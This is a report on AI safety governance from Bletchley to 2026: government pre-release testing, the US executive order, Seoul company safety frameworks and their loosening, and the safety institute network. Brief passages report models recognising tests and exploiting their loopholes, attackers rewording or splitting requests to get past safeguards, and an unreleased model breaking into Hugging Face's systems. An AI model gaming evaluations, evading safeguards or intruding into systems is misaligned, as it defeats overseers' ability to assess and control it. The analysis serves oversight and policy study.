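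The institute tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, partly on a simulated company network. Taking full control of that network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each step depends on earlier ones, so the exercise tests whether a model can sustain a long operation as well as use individual techniques. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On average it completed 22 steps.

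The institute also explained that this did not prove the model could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is therefore strong evidence about weakly defended systems but much weaker evidence about hardened ones.

The test did not visibly change the release. Anthropic had already decided to limit the model to selected organisations when it announced it, and the institute published its findings afterwards. The institute independently confirmed a claim that would otherwise have rested on Anthropic's word. This was useful because a company can gain publicity by calling its own product dangerous, and security experts cited the findings widely.

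ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, provides better evidence that government testers got faults fixed. In September, OpenAI reported that the US institute had found two new security vulnerabilities, which an attacker could have combined with another technique to take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to engineering changes.

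### American testing and the executive order of June 2026

The United States made its own agreements with individual companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the US institute access to new models before and after release, as Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reports. The institute continued this work after the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

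In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had in practice settled the question of access that the Bletchley participants left open. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the government renegotiated its earlier ones to suit its current policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

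On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The government also helps choose the trusted partners. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

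This is more precise than the Bletchley statement because it names a responsible official and a time period. But 30 days is a maximum, counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. The test for which models are covered is also narrower. A model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not meet it, although the Bletchley participants wanted tests for a range of risks to security, safety and society.

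The public can see very little of how the framework operates. The White House completed it by the August deadline but would not publish it, and the capability threshold is classified, according to TNW's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Secrecy about a method for finding dangerous cyber capabilities has an obvious justification, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company has complied or whether the government tests thoroughly.

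Even without a licensing rule, the administration changed several releases that summer. A Commerce Department directive made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports these events and a protest from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who thought such restrictions would make America lose its lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The participants at Bletchley had not agreed what should follow a worrying assessment. In the American cases, a government with legal power over the companies decided, acting on domestic authority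 and without reference to the summit.

### Britain loses its early look

The American arrangements also affected the UK's access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the order's "trusted partners" might include foreign governments, but in August nobody would confirm it. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations without first giving it to the UK institute, though comparable American organisations did get access. TNW, citing the Financial Times, described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to check because the UK will not say which models it has received. The British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier.

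Three weeks later, the problem appeared to stem less from one company's decision than from US government policy. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the UK until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the UK could test a model before launch only if the Americans finished early and the company was willing to wait.

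Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that the UK institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, American testing is a poor substitute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such decisions and thought it unserious for the UK to rely on its institute beyond the next two years. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, concluded that testing should be mandatory.

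The Labour Party had already promised Newton-Rex's remedy on the second day of the Bletchley summit, when it said it would make companies submit new models for independent tests before release. Labour won the election of July 2024, but more than two years later the institute still depended on companies to submit models voluntarily. A British law would probably have helped with models on sale in the UK, but it is less clear that it could have forced an American company to defy the US government over a model available only to a few partners.

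### How much of the testing came from the summit

The UK institute credits the Bletchley agreement with improving company cooperation, and the claim has some merit. Sunak's government needed an achievement to announce, and the summit gave it a reason and a deadline for turning a temporary taskforce into a lasting institute. The summit also got companies that had made no earlier promise to the UK, such as Meta, Microsoft and xAI, to agree that outsiders should test frontier models.

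Bletchley's contribution looks smaller given what companies had already promised. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the UK access in June 2023, and a month later seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their systems before release. The first three also have the best-documented record of giving governments early access. If Bletchley had a large additional effect, one would expect to see it among the companies that had promised the UK nothing beforehand, but there is little evidence of one. Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI two and a half years after the summit, when the White House had become more worried about cyber capabilities. The 2024 and 2026 announcements did not include Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon Web Services or Inflection AI.

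Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a private laboratory cannot learn, and a favourable review reassures customers. Voluntary testing may also make mandatory tests less likely. These benefits last only while testing is cheap and quick, which is consistent with the companies' request in early 2024 that the institute speed up.

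American testing grew most in 2026, under an administration with little attachment to the Bletchley process. Domestic pressure was still producing new promises at the end of the year. In September six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the two sides agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which relayed a report from the news site Semafor.

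The summit probably led Britain to start testing earlier and to create a permanent body for it. Domestic decisions and company interest explain most of the rest. The events of September 2026 support this reading. When American policy conflicted with the cooperation described at Bletchley, the companies followed American policy, and the 2023 statement gave the UK no grounds to object.

### The International AI Safety Report

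The third Bletchley text has a better record. The countries agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and the summit chair set out the terms in *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023). The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work and agreed to run the secretariat. A group of academics would write the report, with advice from a panel representing the countries at the summit and other partners. They would summarise existing research, identify priorities for further research and publish before the next summit, but would not do new research or make policy recommendations.

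That last condition probably made it easier for rival governments to support the same document. It also limits the report's effect, because a government can accept every finding without accepting that it should act.

Bengio's group met the deadline by publishing an interim edition on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Research was moving too fast for a yearly report, so the group added two shorter updates in October and November 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. That edition's advisory panel had members from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that the United States, which had backed the 2025 edition, declined to back the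 2026 one.

The 2026 edition reports that developers have made it harder to extract dangerous answers from their models, but users can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The November 2025 update found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. The experts therefore favour several layers of protection, so that a failure in one does not lead directly to harm. They also warn that anyone can remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, and that developers cannot recall such models after release.

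There is little evidence on how well any of these measures work in practice. Companies keep much of the relevant information private, and results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. The edition adds that testing has become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This weakens the case for relying on the Bletchley testing agreement, because an institute could have full access to every model a month before release and still miss a dangerous capability that a model did not display during testing.

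The report is the Bletchley text that has been most clearly carried out, which few people would have predicted in 2023. It is also the one that depended most on the summit for its existence. Academics would have reviewed the research anyway, and politicians were already calling for an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel, but no other body at the time had the backing of governments on both sides of the US–China rivalry. The UN has since created its own scientific panel.

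The scientific report's influence on policy is harder to establish. At Seoul, ministers welcomed the interim edition. In May 2025, researchers from several countries used the first full edition as the basis for the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. A month later, an expert group convened by California's governor cited the scientific report, among many other sources, in its own report on frontier AI policy. The state's legislators drew on that group's work for a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

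## Seoul, May 2024: what AI companies promised and what they published

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them. The promise was more specific than the Bletchley statement on testing, which had left open what each company had to do and by when, and anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had published a framework. Four more companies signed later. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by March 2025, and the number was unchanged a year later. Most of the frameworks are vague on the most important points, and the leading companies have since loosened theirs.

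### The eight commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, consist of eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. The first five come under managing risk, the sixth under accountability and the last two under transparency. The companies promised to:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
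2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close each model comes to them;
3. explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all of this;
6. adhere to the first five commitments, and assign the roles and resources needed;
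7. publish how they are carrying out the first six, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit;
8. explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

Commitments 2 and 4 are the most demanding. Under commitment 2, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. The commitment also includes a useful test: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

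Under commitment 4, a company continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk that low, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise covers development as well as release, which matters because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a company can lose control of one it uses only internally.

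Each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, which weakens the commitments. A company with a very high threshold could keep every promise and never hold back a model.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, so a company whose models are a year behind the leading ones could argue that it has nothing to assess. The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, as long as they do so openly and explain why.

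| Question | Publish a framework | Set thresholds | Stop above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the act? | Each signatory | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| What is the act? | Publish a policy on severe risks | Define intolerable risk so that others can tell when a model reaches it | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold |
| By when? | The Paris summit, February 2025 | The same date | Whenever the company judges that the case has arisen |
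| Who checks? | Anyone can see whether the document exists | Nobody | The company itself |
| What follows if the party does not do it? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The first column is about as good as voluntary summit promises get, but by the third column, only the company judges its own conduct.

### Who signed, and what governments agreed

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, emphasised their geographical spread. They included one Chinese company, Zhipu, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined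 on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), a few days before the deadline for publishing.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, did not sign the Seoul commitments. But Chinese companies drew up their own domestic commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul text in their language on testing for severe threats, openness about what models can do and internal structures for security.

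The governments made less demanding commitments than the companies did. The leaders' Seoul Declaration called for human-centric AI in line with the rule of law, narrower digital divides and more international cooperation, according to the summary *The Seoul Declaration And Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it did not assign specific actions to named countries, although the leaders also backed a network of AI safety institutes.

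On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went slightly further and agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* calls this a first and includes help with building biological or chemical weapons among the risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the signatories, which did not include China, and notes that the statement was not specific.

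Under Commitment 2, the companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, but at Seoul the governments had only agreed to start working on such agreements. The companies had less than nine months to publish, so each wrote its own definition of intolerable risk.

### How many companies published

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, keeps an index of companies' safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 it listed twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It had listed the same twelve in March 2025, just after the Paris summit, when xAI's was still a draft.

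Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on devices. METR (2025) describes both documents as responses to Seoul. Counting both companies raises compliance from 12 of 20 (60 percent) to 14 (70 percent). The lower figure seems fairer, because the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and a description of ordinary corporate governance does not meet that promise.

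The total had not grown by March 2026, when Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted twelve companies, including Anthropic. As of 3 June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI.

Zhipu's failure to publish a framework is particularly odd because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, has supported a much more drastic measure. He said in the Seoul announcement that robust safety measures were "imperative", and later signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since it has signed an EU code whose signatories must give their frameworks to regulators, but that would not fulfil its promise to publish one.

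### What the frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

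Two researchers did the initial scoring of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, and two others reviewed all of it for consistency. Scores ranged from 0 percent, meaning that the company did not mention the matter, to 100 percent. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". Each score was published with the passage it was based on and the reasons for it.

| Company | Overall score | Framework before the Seoul summit? |
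|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | No |
| Meta | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | No |
| Amazon | 18% | No |
| xAI | 16% | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No |
| Magic | 11% | No |
| Naver | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No |

The median score is 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and it is much stricter than the Seoul text. A company could score 30 percent and still have done everything it promised in Seoul. But some of the criteria overlap with the commitments, and scores on these show how well the companies carried out the substance of their promises.

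One promise was that outsiders should be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for measurable thresholds of model capability. They tended to use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", or significant help to someone trying to build a weapon, without saying how much help would be meaningful. OpenAI set a more specific threshold for AI that improves itself. It is a generational advance, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is specific enough for outsiders to debate whether a model has crossed the threshold, though they might disagree about what counts as a generation.

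The companies did little better on the promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, with 50 percent each, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development at its "critical" thresholds, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Meta's promise applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not cover a model that was just as dangerous as a rival's existing product.

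On accountability (commitment 6), the companies did best at describing how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for this. They did much worse at having people who could challenge that decision. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

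Three gaps ran through nearly all the documents:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored zero for plans to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. OpenAI's first framework had a dedicated workstream for this, which later disappeared.
- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but no company said what probability of such harm it would accept.
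- **Loss of control.** The median score was 6 percent for measures against models that act against their developers' intentions. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

The last gap is probably due as much to the science as to the companies, since nobody yet knows how to control a highly capable model reliably. The companies don't have that excuse for the missing audits. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and an AI company could do the same.

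Stelling and colleagues based their grades only on the frameworks, so a careful company could score below a careless one that wrote a longer document. They gave credit for having a threshold, even if it was too high to be triggered. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. They also ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, unlike other assessments that look at more than the framework.

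The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts reached a similar view using a different method. In the institute's 2026 index, they gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Zhipu, which signed at Seoul but never published a framework, received a D-, as did Alibaba, which never signed.

### A comparison with the White House commitments

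The Seoul commitments had a precedent in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House from July 2023. The Seoul text opens with a list of eight "current best practices", from testing by outside experts to labels for AI-generated content, each matching one of the eight White House commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 16 companies that signed those commitments had done by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their wording, and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

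The companies did worst on protecting model weights against theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 probably had good security but preferred not to describe it, and only one of the eight White House commitments had required the companies to publish anything. A zero therefore means only that the public has no evidence that the company kept its promise.

The gap between 53 percent and the 18 percent median for the Seoul frameworks does not show that the White House did better. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had done something at all, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how thoroughly it had planned for it by the standards of a nuclear plant.

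Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as completion, fit the kind of company making them and allow the public to verify the result. The Seoul text improves on the first and third points, because companies must publish a framework by a deadline and anyone can read it, but it does little about the second. Samsung, which puts AI into phones, and Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models, committed to publishing the same kind of document. This mismatch may partly explain why Samsung's framework covers AI on devices.

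### How companies have loosened their frameworks

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. So a company can weaken its framework without breaking its commitments, but it breaks a specific promise if it does so without a public explanation.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It cut its four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical", and stopped treating mass persuasion as a risk to assess before release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would also consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness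 Framework*, welcomed the new attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but found the sections on safeguards too loose to be much of a commitment.

xAI's changes are harder to defend. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI also released it without a model card, the usual public summary of test results, despite having promised to share such results. The final framework appeared in August without the thresholds. The commitment to outside testing had gone as well, and "would" had become "may" in many places.

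Google DeepMind made a similar but milder revision in September 2025. Its earlier framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new one refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to weigh a model's risk against the risk from competitors' models. But it broadened the framework to cover manipulation and models that undermine human control. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker parts of either company's revision. On that evidence, both companies fell short of the Seoul promise to give reasons.

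Anthropic made the largest change and explained it at the greatest length. Its original policy of September 2023 implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It backed a lengthy laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
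- Governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness first.
- The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued, according to Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also promised a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally.

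Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, mainly because a company without a pause commitment is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. They came to think that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

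They also point out that the old promise to stop was weaker than it looked. It depended on what rivals did, because a footnote allowed Anthropic, one of the strongest signatories, to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The original version limited this to extreme emergencies, but Anthropic broadened it in the second version in October 2024, five months after Seoul.

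Other companies have adopted the same condition. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

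A reasonable argument for the condition is that if a dangerous capability is already on the market, one company's restraint protects nobody and may let a less careful rival take the lead. But when every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all of them.

This is the enforcement problem that Downs and colleagues identified in demanding treaties. The Seoul companies signed a joint text, but the hosts settled for separate promises that each company could later withdraw on its own. No company's duty to stop depended on the others stopping, and nobody could penalise one that carried on. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that leading companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. A summit would be a natural place to negotiate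 those terms.

OpenAI may have provided the hardest test so far. In August 2026 it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the level at which its 2025 framework calls for halting further development. It announced stronger monitoring and said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later released Astra. Its safeguards may have been good enough to justify the release, but OpenAI was responsible for both judging them and revising the rules.

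AI companies now revise their safety frameworks often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. To judge whether a company followed its framework, a reader needs to know which version applied at the time.

### How many frameworks the summit caused

The Seoul promise allows a rough estimate of additional effect. Three of the twelve frameworks are older than the summit. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its framework later that year. Google DeepMind published on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The British government allowed for such cases by asking companies to publish "where they have not done so already". That leaves:

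12 published − 3 older than the summit = 9

Of the 20 signatories, 17 had no framework before the Seoul summit. Nine of those 17 published one afterward, so at most nine frameworks exist because of the summit. Their compliance rate of 53 percent is more revealing than the 60 percent for the whole group, which includes three signatories that already had frameworks.

The true number is probably lower than nine, because Magic seems to have published before it signed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) counts four companies that had frameworks in September 2024 and another 13 that had signed at Seoul but had not yet published one. Those 13 plus Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make up the original 16 signatories, so the fourth company with a framework must have been outside that group, and was almost certainly Magic.

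Frameworks were also spreading without the summit. Anthropic says it hoped to start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks within eight months. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would have faced growing pressure to do the same, and laws in California and the EU now require large developers to have frameworks. OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to show how it meets those laws (OpenAI, 2026). For the biggest companies, Seoul may only have brought publication forward by about a year.

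Other evidence suggests a larger effect. The number of frameworks rose from four in September 2024 to twelve by March 2025, then stayed at twelve for at least a year. The rapid rise, with the Paris summit near its end, suggests that companies were working to a deadline. If they had been copying one another at their own pace, the number would probably have risen more steadily. The later standstill is weaker evidence, because the companies that had not published by then were presumably the least willing to do so.

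Subtracting Google DeepMind's framework may also be a mistake, because the company published it four days before the summit and may well have had the summit in mind. If negotiations shape what the parties want, as Chayes and Chayes hold, the framework was at least partly a result of the Seoul summit, and the upper bound would be ten.

Perhaps four or five frameworks would not exist today without the summit. Excluding Magic, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft from the nine leaves Cohere, G42, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, and California's law might have required one from xAI anyway. Of these five, only xAI is a leading developer of frontier models. The summit therefore seems to have most clearly affected companies whose models were less likely to cross a dangerous threshold.

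The nine frameworks that followed the summit were also weaker, averaging 16 percent on Stelling and colleagues' scores, compared with 29 percent for the three older ones. Experience explains part of the difference, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already revised their frameworks.

### Whether a weak common template was worth having

Despite the low grades, the template and the deadline had some value. Before Seoul, a company could describe its approach to safety however it liked. Afterwards, a dozen companies had published documents on the same subjects. METR found common elements in them, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards and conditions for halting. Stelling and colleagues could grade twelve companies on the same 65 criteria only because the texts were comparable. Publication also let outsiders see exactly which words xAI and Google DeepMind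 had removed.

Bringing in smaller companies produced some good ideas. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers. G42 promised annual external audits and set up a risk committee of senior managers. Naver, which scored only 10 percent overall, committed to evaluating its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. Nvidia committed to regular safety drills. Such promises are easier for a company whose models pose less danger, so they do not prove that OpenAI or Google could do the same as easily, but they make it harder for the leading developers to claim that no company could.

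In the British announcement of the commitments, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted that they would speed up shared standards, help the public judge companies and inform policy. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Garfinkel's forecast has proved fairly accurate, and legislators later built on the frameworks.

The main objection is that a weak framework can be worse than none if it reassures people. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. This is a serious risk with a promise to stop, because a government that believes companies will halt voluntarily has less reason to prepare to force them to. The risk is smaller with a published document that critics can read and grade. On balance the template was worth having, mostly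 because it showed what companies were and were not prepared to promise.

The hosts could have got more from the commitments with little extra effort. They set a deadline for the first version of each framework but not for a second, and they did not assign anyone to read the frameworks or ask for the missing ones. A list of the companies that had not published a framework could have been read out at the Paris summit without a treaty or a new institution.

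## Government AI safety institutes and their joint tests, 2024 to 2026

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to link the government bodies that test AI. Those bodies formed an international network six months later and published three joint testing exercises by July 2025. They learned a lot about testing models, largely by finding how easily careful teams can get different scores. They have published none since, and no government has made their shared methods a legal test or a condition for releasing a model.

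### From the Seoul statement to San Francisco

The ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley statement on testing also signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, they express a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and list steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating tests and datasets together. They set no date, made no one responsible and arranged no check on progress. In its press release, the UK government went further than the text and announced that the agreement "has committed nations to work together" to launch the network.

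The statement is worded as a declaration, but the governments acted on it quickly. The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, exactly six months later. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which described themselves as technical organisations. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among them. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the American government announced in September that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not a member, and Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called its absence notable.

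The United States became the network's first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three areas of work: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment for advanced AI. The launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content, according to Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. This money did not fund the running of the network, and the institutes used their own staff and computers for the joint tests.

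The network has no right of access to any model and cannot require a company to delay a release or fix a fault. Some members have more power at home. The EU's AI Office, for instance, enforces rules on general-purpose models under EU law. The Seoul statement refers to the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems", which does not suggest testing before release. The institutes mostly avoided the problem of access by choosing models whose weights anyone can download.

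| Published | Leading institutes | Models | What they tested | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | Joint lead |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber skills | Comments on the cyber analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Four unnamed models | Agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; cyber skills | None, but others used American test code |

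### One model, three scores

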